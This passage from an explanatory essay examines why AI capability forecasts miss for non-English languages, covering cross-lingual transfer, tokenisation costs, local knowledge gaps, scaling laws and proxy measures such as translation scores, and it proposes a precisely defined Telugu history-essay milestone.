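The remaining six are transcription, three kinds of question answering, the history essay and explaining moves in a game. By a rough count, 12 of the 32 milestones involve human language, so half of those came early, compared with a quarter of the other 20. Language tasks were therefore somewhat more likely to surprise the respondents. But they were surprised by how well ChatGPT and Whisper did in English, the language with the most tests.

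### A fixed number of years ahead

Asterisk suggests that many respondents had no real date in mind and chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable. The idea comes from Platt's Law, a half-serious observation by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If people always answer *k* years, then the date they give in year *t* is

date = t + k

and it moves one year later with every year that passes. If they have a real date in mind and learn nothing new, it doesn't move at all. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later in six years, halfway between the two.

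Some of that movement could reflect learning, since respondents in 2022 knew that AI still hadn't mastered *Angry Birds* or laundry and were right to choose later dates. Respondents also seem to favour round numbers, though not always the same one. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five. For transcription, the expected wait fell from ten years to five, so the date moved only from 2026 to 2027.

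Other answers suggest that respondents had no firm dates in mind. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The events are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording and order of the questions.

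Hobbyist and professional forecasters also find AI harder than other subjects. Asterisk cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on the AI questions and by 1.25 points on all questions together, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

### What is left for English-centred testing to explain

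If someone uses the English date for another language without changing it, the error has two parts:

years too late in language *l* = years too late in English − language lag

A negative result means that the forecast was too early. The first part is the general difficulty of dating AI, and only the second has to do with languages. For the history essay, the combined 2016 date was nearly three years too late in English. The lags measured on MMLU allow a rough calculation for other languages:

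| Language | Lag on knowledge questions | Essay forecast, if writing had the same lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | none | nearly 3 years too late |
| Latvian | under 5 months | about 2½ years too late |
| Telugu | 12 to 15 months | 1½ to 2 years too late |
| Giriama | 26 to 32 months | a few months too late |

Writing probably lagged by more than this, especially in Giriama, which few people write, so the real errors for these languages were smaller than in the table or in the opposite direction. But the calculation shows that a forecaster could ignore a language and still get its date nearly right, because being too cautious about AI offset being too optimistic about the language.

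English-centred testing explains little of the forecasting error for high-resource languages such as French, German and Spanish. These languages actually trail English mostly by months, while the surveys missed some English dates by one to three years. When the tests did mislead people, they often made these languages look worse than they were, as in the French mathematics results, which leads forecasters to predict dates that are too late.

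Forecasters risk predicting writing or speech abilities in Hindi, Telugu and Swahili too early if they infer them from good results on translated knowledge tests.

English-centred testing probably matters most for languages such as Yoruba, Wolof and Giriama, and for the thousands that have no test. A forecaster who uses the English date for another language will usually be too early, and the error can be several years if that language lags English by more than the English forecast was late. For transcription, the combined 2016 forecast was only about a year and a half too late for English, so any language with a longer lag reached the capability after the forecast date. A forecaster who relies on one old score from the language itself may be too late, as the Hausa results show.

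The published answers don't show how much of a lag the survey respondents expected. Some may have thought only of English when they estimated a date for the transcription milestone, while others may have added several years for Hindi or Amharic.

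## How abilities carry over from English, and what holds them back

A forecaster who estimated a language's lag behind English from the amount of text or speech it has would do fairly well for Whisper, whose error rates depended mostly on hours of transcribed audio, but badly for language models. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored higher in Welsh and Swahili than the best model of five months earlier had scored in English, although both languages have only a tiny fraction as much text as English.

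The explanation is cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of an ability learned mainly from data in another. A model that has learned from English text how compound interest works doesn't have to learn it again from Welsh. It needs only enough Welsh to understand the question and give the answer. As a rough formula,

chance of a right answer = r × s × w

where r is the chance that the model reads the question correctly, s the chance that it solves the problem, and w the chance that it expresses the answer correctly. Text in the language mostly affects r and w, while training in English can raise s for every language at once.

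In an invented example, a model reads a language correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of expressing an answer correctly, w, is 1 on a multiple-choice test, where it only has to name a letter, and 0.5 when it has to write a paragraph. If better English training raises its chance of solving the problem, s, from 0.5 to 0.8, the multiple-choice score rises from 45% to 72% and the writing score from 22.5% to 36%, with no new text in the language. A forecaster who looked only at the supply of that text would have predicted no change. Even if s rose to 1, the writing score would reach only 45%.

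The formula treats the steps as independent, which isn't quite right, since a model can sometimes work out a misread word from its context.

### Instructions in languages that were barely in the training

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was an early surprise when OpenAI described it in 2022. OpenAI had further trained GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text, on human demonstrations and rankings of answers so that it would do what users asked. Ouyang and colleagues report in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that more than 96% of the instructions in this data were in English. The model still often followed instructions in other languages, such as a French request for a story about a frog, though it sometimes replied in English.

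Ouyang and colleagues gave examples rather than success rates by language, so their result shows that transfer happened but not how well it worked. A year later Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the team still didn't know why the transfer happened.

The ability to follow instructions carried over to other languages partly because only the additional training was almost entirely in English. GPT-3 had already learned from a huge collection of text in which about 7% of the words were in other languages. It could therefore read and continue French, and only had to learn to carry out requests. It seems to have learned this once for all the languages it could read.

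Later experiments support this explanation and show its limits. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham and colleagues found that adding only 40 examples in other languages to an English training set clearly improved how well a model followed instructions in those languages and in others not included in the examples. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Chirkova and Nikoulina trained models on English instructions only. The models gave helpful answers in the right language but got many facts wrong and made occasional errors of grammar or style.

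### What happens inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers that represent the text. Researchers are fairly confident that the early layers turn words into representations of their meaning that are partly the same for every language, the middle layers use these to work out an answer, and the last few turn the answer into words of the target language.

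Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) provide much of the evidence in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They had two models, each with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Meta had tuned one model, Llama 3.1, to follow instructions in eight languages, and Cohere had tuned the other, Aya 23, to do so in 23. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to see which word a model would have produced if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

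The best evidence on the reading step comes from a failure by Aya 23. When the input was Telugu, the model rarely arrived at the right meaning in any language, even if the target was French, which it handles well. Llama 3.1 handled Telugu input about as well as Hindi or Spanish. GPT-4 had the same kind of failure with Quechua in 2023, and it mostly disappeared once the questions were in English.

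To study the shared middle step, Bafna and colleagues looked at words that the models translated correctly. For about 92% of these words, the right answer had already appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. English made up 48.5% of the correct early answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya 23, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. The mix of languages was similar whichever language the model had to produce. The models then switched to the target language in roughly the last four layers.

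Seeing an English word at a middle layer doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by changing the model's internal state. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same internal features active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. This is much stronger evidence that the languages share internal mechanisms, though it covers only a few simple tasks in three high-resource languages.

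### Knowing the answer but failing to write it

Bafna and colleagues' main claim, the translation barrier hypothesis, is that much of the bad output in low-resource languages comes from the last step, when the model has found the right concept but can't put it into the target language.

To test this, they compared the share of words that were right at some earlier layer in any language except the source (I) with the share that were right in the final output (F). The part of all failures that they attribute to the last step is

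(I − F) / (1 − F)

Suppose a model has the right concept for 80 of 100 words but produces only 20 correct words in Marathi. It had the right concept for 60 of the 80 words it got wrong, so the last step, turning the concept into a Marathi word, accounts for 75% of the failures. In the real data, the last step accounted for more than half of the failures in 78% of language pairs for Llama 3.1 and 65% for Aya 23. Its share was especially high when the target language was low-resource. When the source language was low-resource, most failures came from the earlier steps.

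These shares may be somewhat too high. Google Translate supplied the lists of acceptable answers, so a correct Marathi synonym missing from the list counted as a failure of the last step, whereas an earlier layer counted as correct if it had the right word in any of more than 30 languages. The models are also small, and the task covers only single words. Still, the difference between low- and high-resource target languages fits the idea that producing a language takes more data than understanding it. It also fits the round-trip translation results, in which leading models did far worse in low-resource languages.

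The hypothesis implies that a model may be able to answer a question about malaria in a language long before it can explain the answer in that language. Developers can shorten this delay by having the model answer in English and translating the answer with a separate system, if a good one exists for the language.

### Which language a model reasons in

Reasoning models usually write out their steps in English, even when the question is in another language. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared this with reasoning in the language of the question. They got open-weight models to switch languages by instructing them to and supplying the first few words of the reasoning.

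They used an easy test, MGSM, and a hard one, GPQA Diamond. MGSM is the set of 250 school mathematics problems on which GPT-5 had seemed so weak in French. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions that require expert knowledge, which they translated into Danish and five Indian languages. Reasoning in English generally gave more correct answers on both tests. On MGSM, the advantage was small for high-resource languages and grew as a language's resources decreased. On GPQA Diamond, it was much larger, except in Danish, the only high-resource language among the translations.

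Reasoning in English also has a weakness, because the model first has to translate the question and may mistranslate it. Saji and colleagues used a language model to look for errors that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. On the easy test, translation caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On the hard test, the figures ranged only from 33% to 44%.

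Translation can cause more wrong answers on the hard test even though it accounts for a smaller share of the errors there. For example, if a model got 10% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones wrong (invented rates), and translation caused 77% of the easy errors and 44% of the hard ones, it would account for wrong answers on 7.7% of the easy problems and 22% of the hard ones. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-4o mini classified the errors and may itself misread Malayalam or Gujarati.

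Answering a hard question in Telugu and reasoning in Telugu are therefore separate abilities, and models will probably gain the second later. The difference matters to a teacher who wants pupils to follow a model's reasoning, and to anyone who has to check it but doesn't read English.

### Tokenisation

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains that developers usually start this list with an alphabet. A program then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text and joins them into a new token, until the list reaches its planned size. Because the collection is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay in pieces. In OpenAI's GPT-6.1, "meeting" is one token, while the Swedish word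 "mötet" is two, "mö" and "tet".

Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English in the twelve recent models that Silfverström tested for Klang, a Swedish software company. The difference can be much larger for other languages. CLEAR, a research group that studies fairness between languages in AI, compared about 200 languages for *The Tokenizer Tax*. In one model, the language that needed the most tokens took 17 times as many as the one that needed the fewest, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Even among the 20 languages most used online, the ratio was between 1.5 and 5.

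Script matters as well as the amount of text. Models do well in Asturian, a small language of northern Spain that doesn't appear in Common Crawl's language counts, because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Spanish and Italian. Amharic has its own script and tens of millions of speakers. Camara (2026) found in *Inherited Weights* that Amharic needed ten times as many tokens as English in older tokenisers and 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one tested, which dates from 2024 or earlier. Guarani and Quechua, which use Latin letters, are among the Indigenous South American languages that needed only 1.6 to 2.7 times as many.

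More even training data would not remove these differences completely. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes an experiment with about 7,000 tokenisers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Some languages needed considerably more tokens than others for the same content, even when the tokenisers had equal amounts of training data and vocabularies of equal size.

Splitting text into more tokens makes a model more expensive to use and reduces how much text it can take in at once. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared matching English and Bengali texts and found that Bengali took about 5.5 times as many tokens with the Llama 3 tokeniser. A model with a 128,000-token limit can therefore take in only as much Bengali as would fit into about 23,000 tokens in English. Mistral Small's tokeniser used half as many tokens for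 Bengali as Llama 3's, so the number of tokens depends on the developer's choices as well as the script.

Researchers disagree about whether tokenisation also makes models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that, across ten models and 16 African languages, models answered fewer questions correctly in languages where each word took more tokens, though the link may not be causal. Bhowmik and colleagues found only a weak correlation of −0.23 between tokens per word and scores, which means that tokens per word accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores.

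The two results are compatible if the number of tokens per word partly reflects how much text a language has. Languages with little text get few entries in the token list, and models also know them badly for lack of text, so comparing languages mixes the effect of tokenisation with the effect of scarce text. Some African languages, such as Zulu, also put into one word what English spreads over several, which raises the number of tokens per word without making the tokeniser any worse. Bhowmik and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing tokenisers on the same two languages, but their ten models used only four tokenisers, too few to show much. Tokenisation probably harms accuracy somewhat, but a forecaster shouldn't convert a token count into a lag. For example, Swedish costs at least 32% more than English in every model Silfverström tested, but it would be wrong to conclude from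 this that AI is years behind in Swedish.

### Facts that nobody wrote in English

A model can transfer knowledge between languages only if it has learned that knowledge in some language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and licensing exams. It separates questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those on physics, from questions about a particular region. It then divides the regional questions into those about widely documented facts, such as major wars, and those about knowledge recorded mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments or village customs.

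The four commercial models tested scored an average of 14.5 points lower on local knowledge than on well-documented regional facts. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since the local category contains the facts that are hard to find in English. But the failures were concentrated in a few countries. Across all models, performance was no better than guessing on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, both in the original language and in English. That share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria.

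The commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher on questions about a region when the questions were in the original language than when they were translated into English. Faulty translations may explain part of this, but a model may also recall a fact more easily in the language it learned it in. If so, translating every question into English, which helped GPT-4 with Quechua, would make answers about local matters worse.

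### Do larger models close the gap?

Bhowmik and colleagues also offer the clearest evidence that the language gap shrinks as models grow. They translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali with GPT-4o mini and tested ten open-weight models. Another language model judged whether each answer was right, regardless of its format. The average gap between English and Bengali was 30 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and about 10 points for two models with 70 billion.

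Romanou and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared models' scores in the original language with their scores on an English translation, using only questions whose answers are the same everywhere. Larger models scored higher, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the gap between the two scores shrank as models grew.

Their own average scores seem to point the other way:

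| Study | Smaller and larger model | Gap, smaller model | Gap, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhowmik and colleagues (Bengali) | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B | 30.4 points | 9.5 points |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B | 30.3 points | 8.9 points |
| | Mistral 7B and 24B | 29.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Romanou and colleagues (91 languages) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 16.3 points | 10.1 points |
| | Aya Expanse 8B and 32B | 16.5 points | 13.0 points |
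| | Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 9.2 points | 4.0 points |
| | Qwen 3 8B and 32B | 9.6 points | 7.3 points |
| | Apertus 8B and 70B | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |

The gap narrowed in four of the five families that Romanou and colleagues tested at more than one size. Their conclusion rests on a regression, which uses odds instead of points. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the comparison between English and language *l* is

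odds ratio = [p_en / (1 − p_en)] / [p_l / (1 − p_l)]

An odds ratio of 1 between English and another language means there is no gap. Odds are useful because a gap in percentage points has to shrink when English gets close to 100%, even if the other language isn't really catching up. In the Bengali study, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.7% in English and 35.3% in Bengali, an odds ratio of 3.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 84.3% and 74.8%, a ratio of 1.8. The gap roughly halved by odds ratio, but fell by more than two-thirds in percentage points.

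The Bengali figures imply that the odds ratio is divided by about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in size. Romanou and colleagues' regression gives a best estimate of 1.2, if they used natural logarithms, as is usual. But their data are compatible with anything from multiplying the ratio by 1.6 to dividing it by 2.8, a range that easily includes the Bengali result. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because Romanou and colleagues could not tell whether the gap narrows or stays the same.

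The range is probably wide partly because the regression also includes very small models, some with fewer than a billion parameters. A model that is guessing shows no gap between English and other languages, because it does equally badly in all of them. As models grow, they first improve in English, which opens the gap, and later improve in other languages, which closes it. A regression that fits a steady trend averages the opening and the closing. Bhowmik and colleagues started at 3 billion parameters, when English was already well ahead, so they probably saw only the closing.

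The languages differ too. Bengali has plenty of text, while the 91 languages include some that the models could hardly read. In Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia and Kenya, the best model scored 27%, when guessing would give 25%. Growth can't close the gap with English in such a language and may widen it, since scores in English keep improving.

The size of the gap also depends on the type of test. Even in the Bengali study, the gap was about 21 points on MMLU, the benchmark most like Romanou and colleagues' exam questions, and varied little between models. The largest changes came from school mathematics, where a few scores were so odd that Bhowmik and colleagues suspect faults in their own test software.

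Translation errors lower the Bengali scores in Bhowmik and colleagues' study and the English scores in Romanou and colleagues' study. The errors in the English translations may be why Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original languages than in English on questions that should have nothing to do with region. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than the first study measured and larger than the second measured.

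The dispute would be easy to settle, because INCLUDE-2.0 contains 14,694 questions in Bengali and both teams tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the gap on the Bengali questions narrows as sharply as Bhowmik and colleagues found, the studies differ mainly because they covered different languages. Otherwise, they differ because they used different tests.

Changes between model generations matter more than size, though, for estimating when an ability will reach other languages. In Romanou and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had a gap of 4.0 points, and its successor, Gemma 4 with 31 billion, had a gap of 1.2. The gap fell from 7.3 points for Qwen 3 to 4.8 for Qwen 3.5, although the newer model was slightly smaller. Developers evidently improved something other than size, perhaps the mix of languages in the training data.

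### What crosses early and what crosses late

Abilities should carry over first when the hard part of the task doesn't depend on the language and the answer is short. In any language that models read well, school mathematics, science questions and multiple-choice exams should follow English within months. Carrying out simple requests should also come early, as it did with InstructGPT, along with translating texts into English or summarising them in English.

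Tasks that require a lot of good writing in the language should come later. These include essays, translation from English, step-by-step explanations, and letters that must meet conditions on length or form. For a low-resource language, the extra wait could well be years. Transcription is different again because it consists almost entirely of hearing and spelling the language itself. English can contribute little beyond some general patterns of speech, which may be why the hours of training audio in each language predicted Whisper's errors so well.

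Local knowledge will probably come last in many places. Better English training can't supply the name of a Ghanaian drum rhythm that nobody has described in English. Someone has to write it down or record it where developers can find it.

Progress is likely to be sudden in languages that models can barely read. Suppose a model can solve 90% of a set of problems (s = 0.9) but reads only 10% of the questions correctly in some language (r = 0.1), so r × s is 0.09. If a developer then adds enough text in that language to raise r to 0.8, the product jumps to 0.72 in one release. Hausa's rise of almost 47 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o looks like such a jump. Forecasters could not have predicted it from earlier Hausa scores, but they might have if they had known that a developer had acquired a large collection of Hausa text.

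## How to forecast abilities that few people measure

A clinic in Malawi may want to know how well the best models answer questions in Chichewa and find no test results. It can estimate a score from the amount of Chichewa text online, or from how well models translate into Chichewa. A developer can also use what it knows about its own training data. These methods estimate how good a model is, so to predict when models will reach a certain score, a forecaster has to combine them with a record of how English scores rose over time.

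### Predicting a score from text and distance

Models tend to do better in languages that have more text online and whose grammar is similar to that of English. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) measured how well these two traits predict a model's score in a language. They used 100 school mathematics problems that earlier researchers had turned into templates, in which a program can change the names and numbers. They corrected errors in the templates, and native speakers translated and adapted them, so that the set covered 15 languages including English. The researchers tested open-weight models of many sizes, then predicted each language's scores from those of the other 14.

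Their statistical model uses the number of Common Crawl pages in the language and its distance from English on 103 grammatical features, such as word order. It also uses the AI model's size, whether it reasons at length, and how efficiently its tokeniser splits the language. One standard deviation more web pages (on a logarithmic scale) multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, and one standard deviation more distance multiplies them by about 0.78. So if an AI model solves 80% of the problems in one language, it should solve about 65% in a language with one standard deviation fewer pages, and about 76% in one with as many pages but one standard deviation further from English.

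| Average error when predicting | With no information about the language | From text and distance | With ten templates in the language as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the average score of all models in a language | about 9 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| one model's score in a language | about 10 points | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

The method is good at predicting which languages are hard, but much worse at predicting which models will have trouble with a particular language. It predicted that Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, would solve 75% of the problems in English, but the model solved only 23%. Several large models also did far worse in Estonian than predicted. Testing a model on ten templates catches many such surprises, and a native speaker can adapt ten school problems quickly.

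The method partly predicts how often models format their answers correctly, which has little to do with mathematics. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, and models used that format 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. The Marathi scores therefore understate how many problems the models could solve.

In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, Guo and Sasano compared six models in 37 languages on reading, knowledge and round-trip translation. A weighted combination of the amount of web text and grammatical distance correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.87. These figures slightly overstate how well the method predicts performance, because the researchers chose the weighting that best fitted each set of scores. They also left out every language with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, which excludes even Urdu. The study therefore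 doesn't show that the method works for languages with almost no text, where forecasters need it most.

A forecaster could instead look for clues in published papers. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that does this. The researchers hid some papers from the system and had it predict their results. Its average error was about 10 points, ranging from 5 for summaries to 20 for mathematics. When asked which model or language had done best, it was right only 21.6% of the time.

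Enevoldsen and colleagues predicted mathematics scores far more accurately, probably because they gave every model the same problems and instructions, whereas published papers use different tests, prompts and model versions. The system built by Mittal and colleagues had an error of 9.4 points even when it could see results for the same language and the same family of models, compared with 11.9 points when it could see neither. Testing ten problems in the language itself is probably more useful than a long literature search.

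### Translation as a stand-in

Human translators have put the same test sentences into about 200 languages, so translation scores exist for many languages that have no other test. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that translates well into a language also does well at other tasks in it. The study scored 14 models' translations from English with seven automatic measures and compared these scores with the models' results on nine benchmarks.

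The main figures are for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The best measure was xCOMET, a program trained on human judgements of translations, with a median correlation of 0.91. BLEU, which counts only shared word sequences, still reached 0.79.

A correlation is easier to use as an expected error. If scores in different languages have a standard deviation of σ, and a forecaster predicts them from translation quality with a straight line, then

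typical error = σ × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. The last column below assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented figure. Without any translation scores, the typical error would be 15 points.

| What the benchmark tests | Median correlation with translation quality | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.87 | 7 points |
| Reading (Belebele) | 0.83 | 8 points |
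| School mathematics (MGSM) | 0.72 | 10 points |
| Local exams (INCLUDE) | 0.62 | 12 points |

Translation quality is least informative about performance on local exams, probably because a model can translate a sentence about a festival perfectly without knowing when the festival takes place.

BLEU scores predicted reading about equally well whether they came from the translation collection that shares passages with the reading test or from a separate collection of news articles. Familiarity with the shared passages therefore probably doesn't explain the correlation. The common-sense results are more doubtful because that test is a machine translation. Languages that are hard to translate into will have both a faulty test and poor translation scores, which raises the correlation. Some of the other correlations are based on very few languages, at worst three.

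The reference translation can also distort the results. *Nsanku* (2026) covers 43 Ghanaian languages and uses a Bible translation in each as the reference. Siwu, which has few speakers, came first with an average score of 25.7, while Twi, which is used much more online, scored 21.8. The quality and completeness of each Bible translation probably affected the scores. Forecasters can use such scores to compare models on Siwu, but they shouldn't conclude that AI works better in Siwu than in Twi.

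Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation as a first check to decide where to run other tests. That seems right, especially for tasks that need good writing, because translating from English requires a model to write in the other language. But none of their nine benchmarks tests long pieces of writing, so we don't know how well translation predicts the quality of an essay.

### Scaling laws for many languages

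Developers can make predictions before they train a model. They use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its training text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The usual form is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. Researchers find the other constants by training many smaller models.

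For a model that learns many languages, it's unclear what to count as D. An older law, as *ShapleyLaw* (2026) points out, makes predictions only for whole language families and assumes that languages help only their relatives. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a project by researchers at Google, MIT and other institutions, replaced D with a weighted sum:

effective text = text in the language + Σ (weight × text in each helpful language) + weight × all other text

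In these formulas, repeated text also counts for less than new text. If U is the amount of distinct text and λ is the rate at which repetition loses its value, the effective total from one language can never exceed U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, a set of Chichewa texts could never count for more than three times its length, however often it was repeated. A developer with little text therefore can't make up for the shortage by training for longer.

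Longpre and colleagues used 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their law explained 89% of the variation in loss for models larger than those used to fit it, and 82% for new mixtures of languages. For the larger models, earlier laws did worse than guessing the average. The researchers also estimated that covering four times as many languages, without worse performance in any of them, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times as much computing power.

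*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest such law. It covers models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a small share of them for each piece of text. When the researchers predicted the loss of models they had left out when fitting the law, the typical error was 0.033, compared with 0.095 for the ATLAS law. For a larger model trained for longer, the error was about five times as large, at 0.173. That model used only 1.15 billion parameters at a time, very few by commercial standards, so predictions for a leading model could be much further off.

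Dag and colleagues also found that average loss can hide worse performance in individual languages. In one typical case, they restored the average after adding languages, but the model was still worse than before in many of the original languages. A developer that reports only an average could therefore make its model worse in Icelandic without anyone noticing.

People outside the companies can rarely use these laws, because developers seldom publish how much text they used in each language. Loss is also different from ability, though the two can be closely linked. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) found that a measure based on loss explained 95% of the variation between languages in how many mistakes a model made when labelling the parts of words with their meanings. But that task depends almost entirely on knowing the language. Loss on Hausa text is probably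 a weaker guide to whether a model can solve a physics problem in Hausa.

### Adding a lag to an English date

The simplest way to forecast when AI will reach some level in a language is to take the date it reached that level in English and add the lags seen in other languages. As a starting point, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places models and groups of people on one scale according to their scores on about 30 benchmarks, mostly technical and scientific. On this scale, the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024, and experts in the subject in May 2025. The human levels are based on only two to four results per group, so even these dates are rough.

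The table adds lags from knowledge and science tests in 2023 and 2024 to the May 2025 date for experts. Each lag is the midpoint of a range.

| Language | Lag | Expert level on technical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latvian | 4 months | September 2025 |
| Thai | 8 months | January 2026 |
| Telugu | 13½ months | about July 2026 |
| Swahili | 16 months | September 2026 |
| Giriama | 29 months | October 2027 |

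The middle estimate is July 2026, with a range of September 2025 to October 2027. The lag means models in May 2025 were about as good in Giriama as models had been in English in December 2022, when they were just overtaking the average person.

But people chose which languages to test, and they tend to choose those with more text, more money or an interested researcher. One way to correct for this is to weight each tested language's lag by the number of languages that resemble it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) gives the number of languages in each of the six classes of digital resources from 2020. The lowest class has 2,191 languages, the next has 222, and the other four have 72 between them. If Giriama stands for the lowest class, it represents 88% of the languages, and the middle estimate moves to October 2027.

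Even that is probably too early. Giriama is closely related to Swahili, and a native speaker was willing to translate a test into it. Most languages in its class probably lag further behind. A forecaster might guess that 20% of them have a lag of up to 29 months, 40% have one between 29 and 60 months, and 40% have a longer one. Assuming that the other classes all have lags below 29 months,

share of languages at expert level by October 2027 = 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.20 ≈ 30%

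share by May 2030 = 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.40 ≈ 65%

The share reaches half in about April 2029, nearly three years after the uncorrected estimate. The 20–40–40 split is a guess, and it affects the estimate more than any of the measured lags. To replace it with evidence, researchers would need to test a few dozen languages drawn at random from the lowest class. Testing another dozen languages suggested by volunteers would leave the same bias.

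These percentages are shares of languages. To forecast when a capability will reach a given share of people, a forecaster should weight each language by its number of speakers. This would make the forecast date much earlier, because most people speak one of the larger languages.

Nobody has tested this method on a large set of languages. It would have worked for Latvian, whose lag changed little between March 2023 and December 2024, but its forecast for Swahili would have been at least ten months too early because the lag grew between March 2023 and May 2024. Lags on knowledge questions are also probably too short to use for forecasting writing and speech.

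The range has to be even wider if the English date is itself a forecast. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab expected models to pass top human performers around October 2027, but it extrapolated from models no stronger than GPT-5. Forecasters should update that date with newer English results before adding a lag to it.

### Rewriting the essay question

The 2016 survey's milestone for a high-school history essay named no language and no judge. Here is a version that someone could settle:

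*In what year will a publicly available AI system first write history essays in Telugu that get an average mark at least as high as the best quarter of essays by final-year pupils who are taught in Telugu?*

Forecasters would answer the same question separately for English, Swahili and Yoruba, with these rules:

| | 2016 survey | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | none named | Telugu, English, Swahili and Yoruba, each with its own date |
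| Test | an example about whaling | 50 unpublished questions that history teachers write in the language, on history that local pupils study |
| Threshold | "high grades" | the average mark of the best quarter of 200 pupils' essays on the same questions |
| Judge | none | three examiners per essay, all native speakers with no ties to a developer, who don't know which essays are by AI |
| Timing | none | the organisers run the test every January and publish all marks |

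Native speakers write the test, so a model can't pass by knowing only what American textbooks cover. Comparison with the English version shows how much of any forecasting error comes from misjudging AI in general. If marks for individual essays vary by about 12 points out of 100, the average of 50 essays is accurate to within about three points, which is enough for this purpose. The survey's plagiarism condition is unnecessary because it rules out almost nothing.

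The last row of the table is the easiest to forget. If nobody pays the examiners, the question can't be resolved, however good the essays are. The organisers should have the money for the whole period before they ask for forecasts. They should also agree in advance to void the question for any year without a test, because otherwise people may mistake a missing result for a failure.

### A goal for 2031

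On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, government bodies, and African and Indian research groups, announced a goal that needs this kind of definition. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), an estimated 3.4 billion people speak languages under-represented in today's AI models. The organisations want these people to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years.

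The announcement doesn't list the languages or specify how well the tools must work. If a tool counts as soon as it recognises some speech in a language and gives some answer, the goal may already be partly met. Taken literally, though, the goal is extremely demanding, because 3.4 billion is the estimate for everyone who speaks these languages, so it would fail if even one small language lacked a usable tool. The organisations promise to track progress honestly and will spend the coming year working out the details, so they can still agree on a definition before any results come in.

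A better question would ask how many people the tools serve:

people served = Σ (people whose main language is *l*) × (1 if a tool passes the test in *l*, otherwise 0)

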